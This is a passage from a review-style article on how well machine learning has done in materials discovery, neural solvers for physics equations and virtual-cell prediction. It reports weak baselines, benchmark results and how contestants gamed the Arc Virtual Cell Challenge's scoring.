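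That definition removes much of the disagreement, because a disordered product that Leeman and colleagues called a misidentified known compound can now count as a success. The two sides still differ over how well some of the patterns fit. The reviewers who checked the new analysis accepted it, so it seems reasonable to credit the A-Lab with making most of its targets in some form. It showed that robots can plan and carry out solid-state chemistry, but not that predictions lead to new materials. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review published in February 2026, still credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

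### The record by late 2026

Disorder has also caused problems for a more recent system, Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates crystal structures much as an image generator produces pictures. MatterGen proposed the compound TaCr₂O₆ as a proof of concept, and chemists made it, but in a disordered form (Juelsholt, 2025, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*). *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) reports that a later analysis argued the compound belongs to a known family of disordered oxides. Microsoft's team had tried to account for disorder when it checked for novelty.

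Attempts to make predicted compounds have had uneven results. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a group that tried to make 16 compounds predicted to be stable and succeeded with 15, which had the predicted order and previously unreported compositions. Other attempts it cites did much worse. One team explored six predicted three-element systems and found new compounds in only one, and these were not the predicted ones. The chemistry in question therefore probably matters more than the average accuracy of the predictions.

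Self-driving laboratories have a better record when they improve materials that people already know how to make. The February 2026 review describes a German group's system that varied ten settings used to make perovskite solar cells, a promising alternative to silicon, and reached efficiencies above 23%. Another of the group's systems can make and test about 216 thin-film devices in a working day. Such work benefits from quick feedback, because an instrument can measure a solar cell's efficiency directly and nobody has to decide whether the material is new.

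*Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) still presents GNoME's crystals as candidates that people must make and test. Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, mentions more than 500 possible lithium conductors for batteries but no product that uses one. Cheetham and Seshadri doubt that the conductors named in the GNoME paper would suit batteries, because they contain elements that tend to break down at a battery's voltage. It is unclear whether any company sells a product containing a crystal that a learned model proposed first. The best-known study of AI in a company's materials laboratory cannot help answer this because its university has disowned it.

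Materials discovery thus passes the tests that a computer can score. Matbench Discovery provides shared data and a shared task. In the search from formulas, GNoME raised the success rate, as measured by DFT, from 1% to 33%, a clear win over earlier searches. Specialists have widely adopted learned potentials for screening candidates, though DFT and chemists still have to confirm the results. There was also some transfer, because a potential trained on GNoME's calculations could identify good ion conductors among 623 compositions that were not in its training data.

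The field falls short on use. It has no contest like CASP in which teams predict which crystals will form and independent laboratories then try to make them. Such a contest would be slow and expensive, but it would show whether better scores lead to more new materials. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) blame scarce data and the difficulty of synthesis, and argue that progress will require chemical insight as well as AI. The A-Lab's failures support their point about synthesis, since slow reactions were the obstacle for 11 of the 17 targets it could not make. Two of those 11 formed after people reground the powders by hand and heated them to higher temperatures.

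## Solving the equations of physics with neural networks

Learned potentials caught on partly because density functional theory is too slow for much of what chemists want to simulate. Engineers who simulate heat flow, air or water have faster programs, and can make them faster still by accepting a less accurate answer. Many papers claim that neural networks solve the same equations hundreds or thousands of times faster, but most of them compare the network's speed with that of a solver that was slower than it needed to be. In fair comparisons, networks are sometimes faster, mainly when someone needs rough answers to many thousands of similar problems.

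### What a solver does

A partial differential equation relates the way a quantity changes over time to the way it varies in space. For the temperature u of a thin metal rod, the equation is:

∂u/∂t = k × ∂²u/∂x²

The left side is the rate at which the temperature at a point changes. The right side is positive where a point is colder than the average of its immediate surroundings, so cold spots warm up. The constant k is larger for metals that conduct heat well. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity and pressure of a fluid in a similar way, but they are much harder to solve because a moving fluid carries its own motion along.

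Exact formulas exist only for simple cases, so engineers use numerical solvers. A basic solver for the rod divides it into short cells and divides time into short steps. At each step it applies one rule to every cell:

new temperature = old temperature + r × (left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × old temperature)

The number r depends on the metal, the cell size and the length of the step. If r is 0.25, a cell at 20 °C between neighbours at 10 °C and 60 °C warms to 27.5 °C. Smaller cells give a more accurate answer but take more computation. An explicit solver, which calculates each new state directly from the last one, gives useless results if the steps are too long. For a flowing fluid, the longest usable step is roughly the time the fluid takes to cross one cell, so halving the cell width also halves that limit.

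### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed neural network represents the solution to one particular problem. It takes a position and a time as input and gives the temperature there as output. Because the network is just a long formula, the computer can work out exactly how its output changes with position and time, and insert those rates of change into the equation. The two sides will not match at first, and training reduces the mismatch, called the residual. *Adaptive Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual quantity to minimise, which amounts to:

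loss = w₁ × (residual)² + w₂ × (error at the boundary)² + w₃ × (error in the starting state)²

Each term is an average over many sample points, and the weights w balance the three. If measurements are available, a fourth term can fit the network to them. Tahimi (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, works through the procedure by hand for a network with only 22 adjustable numbers. The network came within about 0.04% of the exact solution, though no part of that solution was used in training.

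The drawback is that solving an equation this way means training a network, so a rod with a different starting temperature needs a new round of training. *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?* (Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues, 2023) compared such networks with the finite element method, a standard method that divides an object into small pieces. On three kinds of equation, in up to three dimensions, the networks did not beat it on solution time and accuracy.

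### Neural operators

A neural operator learns from problems that a conventional solver has already solved. A common test problem is Darcy flow, in which water seeps through porous rock. The input is a map of how easily water passes through each part of the rock, and the output is a map of the pressure. After training on perhaps a thousand pairs of these maps, the network can produce the pressure map for a new input in a single pass.

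*Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) describes a version of the best-known design, the Fourier neural operator. The network first turns the input at each grid point into a longer list of numbers. Each layer then breaks the whole map down into waves of different lengths, discards the shortest ones, multiplies the rest by learned weights and adds them back together. This lets every point influence every other point within one layer. A separate local calculation handles finer detail, and after four or more layers the network converts its lists into pressures. Because the learned weights apply to waves rather than grid points, the same network can run on grids of different sizes.

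*Neural Operators for Accelerating Scientific Simulations and Design* (2023) calls these networks a transformative approach, and *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) presents them as "a pathway to replicate deep learning's transformative impact" in science.

### Weak baselines

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, assessed such claims for fluids and related problems. They found 358 candidate papers by searching the publications of researchers known to work on the subject, then every paper that cited either of two key articles. They kept the 82 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed or computational demands with those of a standard solver. The search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather and physics-informed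 networks, which typically take hours to days on problems that a standard solver finishes in minutes or less.

Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim counted a comparison as fair if it was made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the standard solver was an efficient one for that problem. Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) failed at least one of these conditions, 14 met both, and two were doubtful. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

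Breaking the first rule can greatly exaggerate a network's speed-up. Researchers often time a network against the fine-grid solver that produced its training data, although the network is less accurate than that solver. Suppose the solver could match the network's accuracy on a grid with cells eight times as wide. In two dimensions, that grid has 64 times fewer cells, and an explicit flow solver can also take time steps eight times as long, so the computation falls by a factor of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. A network 1,000 times faster than the fine-grid solver is then only about twice as fast as the equally accurate coarse-grid solver.

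Something similar happened with the Fourier neural operator. Its original paper reported 0.005 seconds for the network and 2.2 seconds for a solver on a 256 × 256 grid. McGreivy and Hakim reached the network's accuracy on a 7 × 7 grid, using a solver that fits a curved surface inside each cell. The network, running on a graphics chip, was still faster than their laptop, but only by a factor of seven. They repeated ten comparisons in this way, including the following:

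| Problem | Original claim for the network | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, Fourier neural operator | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| One-dimensional transport, DeepONet (another neural operator) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Two-dimensional flow, network inside a coarse solver | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Poisson's equation in two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

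The stronger baseline beat the network in seven of the ten cases. Deciding which solver counts as efficient takes some judgement, but McGreivy and Hakim published their code and emailed each paper's authors. They received 15 replies, including six disagreements, and changed a few verdicts as a result.

They also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. Of 232 sampled abstracts that reported results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. They then compared the 76 papers with 60 papers on physics-informed networks, whose authors, they argue, must have known that their method was slower. In the first group, 80% of abstracts mentioned relative speed or computing requirements, compared with 8% in the second. This comparison is skewed because the review only included papers that compared speeds. Even so, 53 of the 60 papers on physics-informed networks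 never mentioned how their efficiency compared with that of a standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim regard this as evidence of reporting bias but not proof. They did not examine fields such as solid mechanics.

### Attempts at a shared test

A common contest would make it much harder for researchers to use weak baselines unchallenged, but early attempts did not provide one. *Scientific Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Thiyagalingam, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the existing benchmark collections and found that several mainly measured the speed of computer systems. One of them, Deep500, came with no benchmark problems of its own.

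*PDEBENCH* (Takamoto, Praditia and colleagues, 2022) offers 35 datasets covering 11 problems, from simple one-dimensional transport to three-dimensional gas flow. The Fourier neural operator did best on most measures. It did poorly on shocks, sudden jumps in pressure like those around fast aircraft, because it keeps only long waves, which cannot represent a sharp edge.

*The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) is a larger and harder collection, with 15 terabytes of simulations assembled with specialists, including sound waves in a maze, exploding stars and the aftermath of merging neutron stars. The researchers trained four common networks to predict the next snapshot of each simulation, then fed the predictions back in to forecast further ahead. On their scale, a perfect forecast scores 0 and predicting the average value everywhere scores 1. For steps 13 to 30, even the best network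 scored above 1 on 11 of the 16 problems with a result. The networks were off-the-shelf and trained for at most 12 hours each, so better ones may do well, but the results show how quickly errors build up.

Such collections have not settled which network is best. Huang, Wang and colleagues found in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) that the Fourier neural operator beats the U-Net, a network originally designed for images, on every PDEBench task, but wins only 43% and 20% of the time on two other benchmarks. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026) points out that researchers also score their own entries on PDEBench and The Well, so they can choose to report only their best run.

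The common task framework that Kutz and colleagues argue for is meant to prevent this. Its first version, described in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, keeps the test answers hidden. It began with two chaotic systems. The Lorenz system consists of three numbers that change over time, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes irregular waves along a line. Each method receives 12 scores. Two are for forecasting from clean data, four for removing noise or forecasting despite it, four for learning from very little data, and two for coping with changed settings in the equations. Most of the scores use this formula:

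score = 100 × (1 − size of the error ÷ size of the true values)

A perfect prediction gets 100, and a prediction of zero everywhere gets 0. In a chaotic system tiny errors grow exponentially, so long forecasts only have to get the overall statistics right, much as a climate forecast does. The organisers ran a selection of well-known methods themselves, with these average scores:

| Method | Lorenz | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky |
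|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a network with a memory of earlier steps) | 64.5 | 15.6 |
| DeepONet | 57.8 | 7.0 |
| Reservoir computing (only the last layer learns) | 54.9 | 18.9 |
| Fourier neural operator | 20.5 | −18.5 |
| Physics-informed network | −8.5 | – |
| Always predicting the average | −4.7 | −3.0 |
| Always predicting zero | −39.0 | 0 |

On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, only five of the 12 methods did better than predicting zero. The training sets were deliberately small, which puts large networks at a disadvantage, and neural operators were not designed for this kind of step-by-step forecasting.

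A public challenge on the Lorenz data followed in 2026. *Divide-and-Conquer Modeling for the CTF-4-Science Lorenz Benchmark* (Li, 2026) describes an entry that began with several modern neural networks, the best of which scored 56.55. A much simpler method, which fits a regression to recent values and their products, scored 75.32. Li's final system used different methods for different tasks and scored 79.63. Li chose some of its settings by watching the public score, so the test was not entirely blind, although the last of these adjustments added only about a tenth of a point.

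The field now has plenty of shared data and the beginnings of a blind test, which *CTF4Nuclear* extends to fission and fusion. The test measures how well a method learns a system's behaviour from data, but not its speed against an equally accurate solver, which most of the disputed papers were about.

### Where networks save time

The best evidence for neural operators comes from Huang and Stuart, who compared them with well-chosen solvers at equal accuracy. On all three of their problems, the network was substantially faster when low or moderate accuracy was enough, but the solver did better when high accuracy was needed.

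The network was faster for different reasons on the three problems. For Darcy flow, the solver needed less arithmetic than the network, but the network was still slightly faster on an ordinary processor and about ten times faster again on a graphics chip. The solver ran on a single processor core, so much of that advantage comes from the hardware. For a swirling two-dimensional fluid, the network replaced many small time steps with one large one. For the air pressure on the surface of a car, a solver has to calculate the flow through all the surrounding air repeatedly until it settles, while the network predicts only the surface pressure. Engineers could use such a network to screen many designs, then check the promising ones with a solver.

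Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 8,000 examples of Darcy flow only cut the error from 0.92% to 0.49%. At that rate, halving the error takes about ten times as many examples.

Huang and Stuart deliberately ignored the cost of producing the training data and training the network. McGreivy and Hakim suggest reporting how many times someone must use a network before it has repaid that cost:

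break-even number = (data cost + training cost) ÷ (solver time − network time)

PDEBench gives timings for a two-dimensional gas flow. The solver took 583 seconds per simulation, the network took 0.14 seconds, and training took about 30 hours. If the training set has 1,000 simulations, producing it takes almost another week, and the network saves time overall only after about 1,200 uses. But this comparison uses the precise solver that made the training data. If a coarser solver were as accurate as the network and 512 times faster than the precise one, as in the earlier example, the network would need about 690,000 uses to save time.

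Huang, Wang and colleagues found that, for Darcy flow with 1,000 training examples, the break-even point was about 30,000 uses on a 64 × 64 grid and 900,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. The finer grid made the network slower but no more accurate, so the competing solver could still match its accuracy on a coarse grid. They also calculated that in the main application in the original Fourier neural operator paper, a 440-fold speed-up per use shrinks to about 1.5-fold once all computing time is included.

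Some engineers do need that many simulations, for instance to optimise a shape or to see how uncertain measurements affect a result. Others need an answer immediately, and *NeuralDEM* (2024) uses neural operators to simulate industrial particle flows in real time. Networks also make it easy to calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output, which helps improve a design. Many existing simulators cannot do this, though Huang, Wang and colleagues note that mature conventional methods exist for such problems too.

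On the evidence so far, neural operators are not a clear win. They are faster for some rough calculations, but conventional solvers may be able to match them by using a different setting, which AlexNet's rivals could not have done. Adoption is also limited. Ohana and colleagues wrote in 2024 that learned surrogates faced significant obstacles to wider use, partly because the problems in research datasets were much simpler than those engineers care about. Huang and Stuart expect conventional solvers to remain necessary for checking results and for precise work. They suggest using a network to supply a first guess that a solver then corrects.

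### One model for many kinds of physics

Another weakness is that a network trained on seeping water can't predict how air flows around a car. Several groups are therefore trying to build foundation models for physics, trained on many kinds of simulation. If one worked, an engineer could adapt it with a few examples, and many users would share the original training, which would greatly reduce the break-even number for each user.

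Ohana and colleagues created The Well with such models in mind, but their first results were not encouraging. Networks that work with waves did best on eight of 17 problems and U-Nets on the other nine, with no obvious pattern, and the team concluded that a single model for everything may be hard to build. Since they trained a separate network for each problem, this is only weak evidence about a large model trained on all of them together. In October 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues still advised choosing a method according to the type of problem, the number of simulations needed and the quality of the evidence.

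Weather forecasting is the main exception, probably because its networks learn partly from measurements. A neural operator usually learns only from a solver's output, so its main possible advantage is speed, and a solver can also run faster by giving up accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim would rather see machine learning applied to problems like CASP's, which standard methods cannot solve or can solve only with great effort, and where researchers can check the answers.

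## Virtual cells

Cell biology has a problem of the kind McGreivy and Hakim recommend. No conventional program can calculate how a living cell will react when one of its genes is turned down, because nobody has equations for a whole cell, but a laboratory can measure the reaction to check a prediction. Researchers call a program that predicts such reactions a virtual cell. Neural networks trained on millions of cells have mostly predicted these reactions no better than simple averages do. In the field's main contest, whose second round ended in November 2026, the leading teams relied heavily on existing measurements from other cells.

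### What a virtual cell has to predict

Almost all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but a nerve cell and a liver cell have different ones switched on. When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, so counting the copies shows how active the gene is. Single-cell RNA sequencing does this for many thousands of cells at once by attaching a chemical barcode to the RNA from each cell before reading it. This produces a profile of each cell, which is a list of counts for about 18,000 genes.

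To find out what a gene does, biologists can reduce its activity and see how the activity of other genes changes. One way is CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which uses a disabled form of Cas9, the protein that cuts DNA in gene editing. A short guide molecule leads the disabled Cas9 to the start of the chosen gene, where an attached protein blocks the cell from copying the gene into RNA. The gene stays intact, but the cell makes much less RNA from it, which biologists call a knockdown.

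A method called Perturb-seq combines the two techniques. Biologists give the cells in one dish a mixture of guides, diluted so that most cells receive guides for only one gene. They then sequence the cells together and read off, for each cell, which gene the guides turned down and how active the other genes were. Sequencing destroys the cell, so biologists can't measure the same cell before and after turning down a gene, and they compare averages over many treated and untreated cells.

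Such experiments cover only a small fraction of the possibilities. About 20,000 human genes code for proteins, which makes roughly 200 million possible pairs, and the same knockdown can have different effects in different cell types. Arc Institute, which runs the contest, points out in *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) that many cells that matter in medicine are rare or do not survive well outside the body. A good virtual cell would use data from experiments that people can do to predict the results of those they cannot.

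### Single-cell foundation models

After the success of large language models, several groups built foundation models for cells. Most of these networks, such as scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation, train on gene-activity profiles from millions of cells. They learn to predict hidden values from the visible ones, much as a protein language model predicts missing amino acids. A researcher can simulate a knockdown by setting one gene's activity to zero in a profile and seeing what the network predicts for the other genes.

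This might not work, because the training profiles come mostly from undisturbed cells, so the network learns which genes tend to be active together. The activity of two genes can rise and fall together because a third gene controls both, and in that case turning one of them down does not affect the other.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. They began with an experiment on K562, a line of leukaemia cells that laboratories have grown for decades, in which biologists had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The main baseline simply added up the two single effects:

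predicted activity = activity with A turned up + activity with B turned up − normal activity

If turning up gene A raises a third gene's expression by 2 units and turning up gene B lowers it by 0.5, the baseline predicts that turning up both will raise it by 1.5. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the baseline.

Adding the separate effects of two genes cannot predict surprises, where the genes together do something that neither effect would suggest. A network that had learned some biology might be expected to find these. The full data contained 5,035 surprises among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a third gene, and no network was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts normal activity. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effect, and they were usually wrong when they did. For most genes, three of the networks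 made the same prediction for every pair.

The team also tested knockdowns of single genes that were absent from the networks' training data. None of the deep networks consistently beat the simplest baseline, which always predicted the average result of the knockdowns in the training data. The best method was a simple linear model first trained on knockdowns in another cell line. Training on profiles of undisturbed cells helped only a little, while training on measured knockdowns helped a good deal, which suggests that the networks' weakness lay partly in their training data.

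Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used the datasets on which the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had reported good results, and asked the developers of all the networks to check their code. They suspect that the earlier results looked good because of weak baselines. For example, the linear model in scGPT's evaluation seems to have been set up so that it predicted no change for any new gene. Their comparison covers only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but others have found similar results. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple averages did about as well as established methods across ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), three researchers at Pfizer, beat the leading deep networks with a simple baseline in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

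### Are the metrics at fault?

Defenders of the networks have mainly criticised how predictions are scored. According to Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026), they argue that the metrics are miscalibrated, meaning that a good prediction does not reliably score better than a useless one.

Averaging the error over all genes can have this effect, because most knockdowns have little effect on most genes. Suppose a knockdown changes the expression of 30 of 18,000 genes by one unit each. A program that predicts no change misses all 30, but its average error is only 30 ÷ 18,000, or about 0.0017. A program that predicts all 30 changes perfectly but is off by a hundredth of a unit on every other gene has an average error of about 0.01, six times as large.

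Palla describes two remedies in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*. The first is to weight each gene by how much it really changed, which would give the useless program in the example an error of 1 and the good one an error of 0. The second is a "positive control", in which researchers score a fresh sample of real cells with the same knockdown as if it were a prediction. No model can be expected to do better than a repeat of the experiment, so this score shows how much a model could improve on the baseline.

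These changes are sensible, but weighting has its own drawback. If genes that did not change get no weight, a program can falsely predict changes in hundreds of them without lowering its score.

The reply also doesn't explain everything that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found. For pairs of genes, they also scored predictions on only the genes that changed most, and separately measured how well predicted changes correlated with real ones. Both checks gave the same overall result. The baseline that did best on pairs makes a different prediction for each pair, so a metric that is too lenient on vague predictions would not have helped it much. The case against the metrics is stronger for single knockdowns, where the baseline was an average. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that foundation models do better on the metrics used in some newer benchmarks, and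 considers that "the jury is still out".

### The 2025 contest

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, set up the Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025, modelled on CASP. The challenge tested whether a program could replace a Perturb-seq experiment.

*Behind the Data of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, by Roohani, Dobin and colleagues, describes how they knocked down 300 genes in H1, a line of human embryonic stem cells, and sequenced about 300,000 cells, roughly 1,000 for each knockdown. They chose H1 because most existing data came from cancer lines such as K562, and a program that had merely memorised those data would have trouble with stem cells. The effects of the knockdowns ranged from large to almost none. Entrants received the results for 150 of the genes as training data. Another 50 genes were used for a public leaderboard and the last 100 for the final scoring.

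The organisers used three metrics. The differential expression score (DES) measures whether a program finds the right genes:

DES = genes correctly predicted to change ÷ genes that really changed

If a program lists more genes than really changed, only those with the largest predicted changes count, up to the true number. The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) measures whether a program can tell the knockdowns apart. A computer compares the predicted profile for one knockdown with the measured profiles for all of them, and ranks these by how close they are:

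PDS = 1 − (rank of the right knockdown − 1) ÷ number of knockdowns

If the right one comes sixth out of 100, the score is 0.95, while random guessing scores about 0.5. The last metric was the mean absolute error (MAE) over all genes. The final score was the average of the three metrics, each measured relative to a baseline that always predicts the average response to a knockdown.

More than 5,000 people registered for Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, over 1,200 teams submitted results and over 300 made a final entry. Almost all models did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, according to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. In *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, gmdbioinformatics attributes this to noise from thousands of weakly active genes, which hides the few real changes.

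The rules did not penalise an entry for being worse than the baseline, so an entry slightly worse than the baseline on this metric scored the same as one with absurd predictions. Teams could therefore ignore the error and work on the other two metrics, and they soon found that they could raise the PDS by multiplying all their predictions by a large number.

An example with two genes shows why this works. Suppose that knockdown A really changes them by +2 and −2, and knockdown B by +0.5 and +0.5. A cautious program predicts +0.2 and −0.2 for A, which is the right pattern but ten times too small. The PDS used the sum of the differences as its distance:

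| Prediction for A | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2, −0.2 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Multiplied by 100: +20, −20 | 36 | 40 |

The cautious prediction is closer to B because B's changes are also small, so it counts as a mistake. After multiplication, the prediction is very wrong about both genes, but it is closer to A than to B and gets a perfect score. With large enough numbers, the score depends mainly on whether the predicted changes go in the right direction. The third-placed team analyzed this in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025) and used such scaling in its own entry. lcmchris concluded in *virtual cell challenge* that the PDS had decided almost the whole competition.

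Some entrants also tried to game the DES. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, Chu describes entering with classmates to try out machine learning, but then finding and exploiting features of the training data to raise the score instead.

Arc Institute does not quite regard the scaling as a fault in the metric, since a team still had to get the pattern of changes right. This is fair, but biologists also need to know how large a change will be, and the contest had in effect stopped measuring that. The organisers noticed during the contest but thought it unfair to change the rules, so they added a separate prize for the entry with the best average rank over seven metrics. Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing, won it with a network trained on about seven million cells.

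Simple methods did well on both rankings. The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a pretrained network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene changes in the training data. The team reported that networks alone "did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the three metrics. A small model that trained in minutes took 14th place, according to pablormier's *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes another simple entry. On the seven-metric ranking, where scaling should have helped less, Turbine's team placed third, according to its *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026).

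### The 2026 contest

The organisers made the second round harder. They ran knockdowns in six new cell lines from different tissues and released none of the results. Entrants received only profiles of untreated cells and a list of 300 genes, and had to predict the effect of knocking down each gene. They could train on any public or private data. Three of the cell lines were used for the leaderboard and three for the final test.

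The scoring also changed, and now averaged six metrics. On the scale described in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an entry that predicts the average response to the 300 knockdowns scores 0, and a repeat of the real experiment, which serves as the positive control, scores 1. Even a score of 0 is quite hard to reach, because entrants had no treated cells from these lines and could not calculate the average response. The median score among the 1,458 teams on the leaderboard was 0.071.

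Illumina (2026), a maker of sequencing machines, announced in November that its BioInsight AI Lab had won. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese press account that draws on Arc's own analysis, gives the scores and describes the methods:

| Place | Team | Score | Main source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BioInsight AI Lab (Illumina) | 0.4399 | Its own Billion Cell Atlas |
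| 2 | FlowState (two independent researchers) | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets |
| 3 | X-team (Xaira Therapeutics) | 0.3263 | Its own and outside experiments |

The teams ranked second to seventh finished within 0.02 of each other, so only Illumina's lead was large. Illumina's atlas, released in 2026, records how individual cells from more than 200 disease-related lines respond when CRISPR is used on their genes. Eyal Ben David, who leads the atlas project, credited the depth, variety and quality of the data as well as the algorithm. No other team had the same data, so it is impossible to tell from the contest how much of the lead came from Illumina's methods.

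The leading teams all took roughly the same approach, adjusting existing measurements from other cells to the new cells. Laboratories had already knocked down 277 of the 300 genes in K562 cells and 298 in two other common lines. Illumina used statistical methods from medical research to decide how much weight to give earlier experiments when they disagreed. FlowState spent much of its effort making data from 128 studies comparable, then predicted the direction and size of each change separately. Among the first five teams, only Xaira built its entry around a large foundation model, X-Cell, trained on more than 37 million cells. Even so, Xaira combined the model's output with measured knockdowns and corrected the result statistically.

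Wang and colleagues had AI agents develop a lower-placed entry over 34 days, with a researcher sending a few short messages a day. Their best early entry just averaged the responses that others had measured in related cell lines. It scored 0.1081 on the leaderboard, well above the median, and ranked 596th. Giving more weight to similar cell lines and enlarging the predicted effects raised the score to 0.1323. The biggest gain came after the researcher noticed that one of the six metrics had stayed at zero. That metric gave no credit until the error fell below a fixed limit, so the agents could not use it to see whether they were getting closer. They began to track the raw error, predicted the size of each response separately from its direction, and reached 0.1787. The final version scored 0.2199 on the test lines and came 102nd of 807 teams, at a cost of about $7,700.

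Most of these gains came from using old measurements better and did not require the program to work out anything new about the cell. This fits what David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory committee, said at the award ceremony, that current models do not yet add much to what one could learn by looking up the real measurement in another cell line.

### Too alike, and too many

Arc found, according to DeepTech深科技, that the models underestimate how differently cells respond. For the same knockdown, the responses that the leaderboard's top ten models predicted for different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of only 0.55. Random noise makes measured responses look less alike than they are, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. But one would expect programs that start with a response in one cell and carry it over to another to underestimate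 the differences.

The models are weakest at predicting the part of the response that is specific to a particular cell, and this is also the error that matters most for the contest's purpose. If every cell reacted the same way, biologists could measure a knockdown once in an easy cell line and would not need a virtual cell.

The models also predicted far too many changes. In the leaderboard's cell lines, a knockdown typically changed between 22 and 44 genes. Illumina's entry predicted a median of about 500, and Xaira's between 122 and 136. Even if a list of 500 genes included all 44 that really changed, about nine in ten would be wrong. One possible reason is that simulated cells vary less than real ones, which can make a tiny average difference look statistically significant. Illumina still won, so the six metrics apparently do not penalise overprediction heavily.

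The models scored markedly worse on U-87MG, the most responsive of the three test cell lines. A typical knockdown changed the expression of 102 genes in this brain tumour line, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two. Across all 638 teams that Arc compared, leaderboard and test scores agreed fairly well, but the ranks of the top 20 changed a good deal. Changing only how a program turned a predicted average into individual cells could shift the score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place.

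### The moment Arc is aiming for

Arc Institute wrote in its announcement of the 2026 round that replacing this one kind of experiment with computation, reliably and in any type of cell, would be "the AlphaFold and ImageNet moment we are aiming at", and that it would be pleasantly surprised if anyone got there that year. In its account of the 2025 round, it argued that AlphaFold's breakthrough had less to do with beating a benchmark than with becoming useful enough for biologists. In protein structure the two were hard to separate, because a GDT above 90 meant a structure nearly as good as a measured one. A score of 1 in the 2026 contest is supposed to mean something similar, but the six metrics are new, and an entry could come first with a list of changed genes that few biologists would want to use.

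The field now has shared data and a shared test with hidden answers and new cells, which is more than materials discovery or fluid simulation has. The scoring is the weak part, because Arc replaced its metrics after one round, whereas CASP has used much the same main score for many.

Machine learning has had no clear win in virtual cells. The best score is less than halfway between the score for predicting an average response and the score for repeating the experiment, and the team that achieved it had a large private dataset. The strongest evidence for foundation models is *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind and its partners published on 1 December 2026. CellGemma is a language model trained first on 564 million cell profiles and then on measured responses to drugs, knockdowns and immune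 signals. It learned to predict only how each response differs from the average, so reproducing the average earned no credit in training. Over 32 test settings it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

That is an advance on the networks that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested, and it suggests that measured responses make better training data than undisturbed cells alone. But the developers ran the comparison themselves, and an average is a weaker baseline than the methods that did best in Arc's contest, which start from data on the same knockdown in other cells.

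Judging by the first five teams of 2026, specialists have not switched to foundation models. Transfer looks more promising, since CellGemma is a single model that handles drugs, genes and immune signals. The earlier networks were also meant to be reusable, but a simple linear model gained little from what they had learned about genes.

Turbine argues that a virtual cell should be judged on the task it is meant for, because RNA is only an indirect sign of a cell's state. CellGemma's developers tested their model in roughly this way, on a problem in cancer treatment. CAR T cells are engineered immune cells that attack tumour cells carrying a particular protein on their surface. Thyroid tumours with little of one such protein, GPNMB, can escape them. The team used the model to simulate the effects of 15,000 compounds and of knocking down each gene, looking for anything that would make the tumour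 cells produce more GPNMB. In the laboratory, some of the compounds it picked raised the amount of GPNMB on the cells' surface and helped CAR T cells kill them, although the effect varied between cell lines.

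## Medicines found with AI

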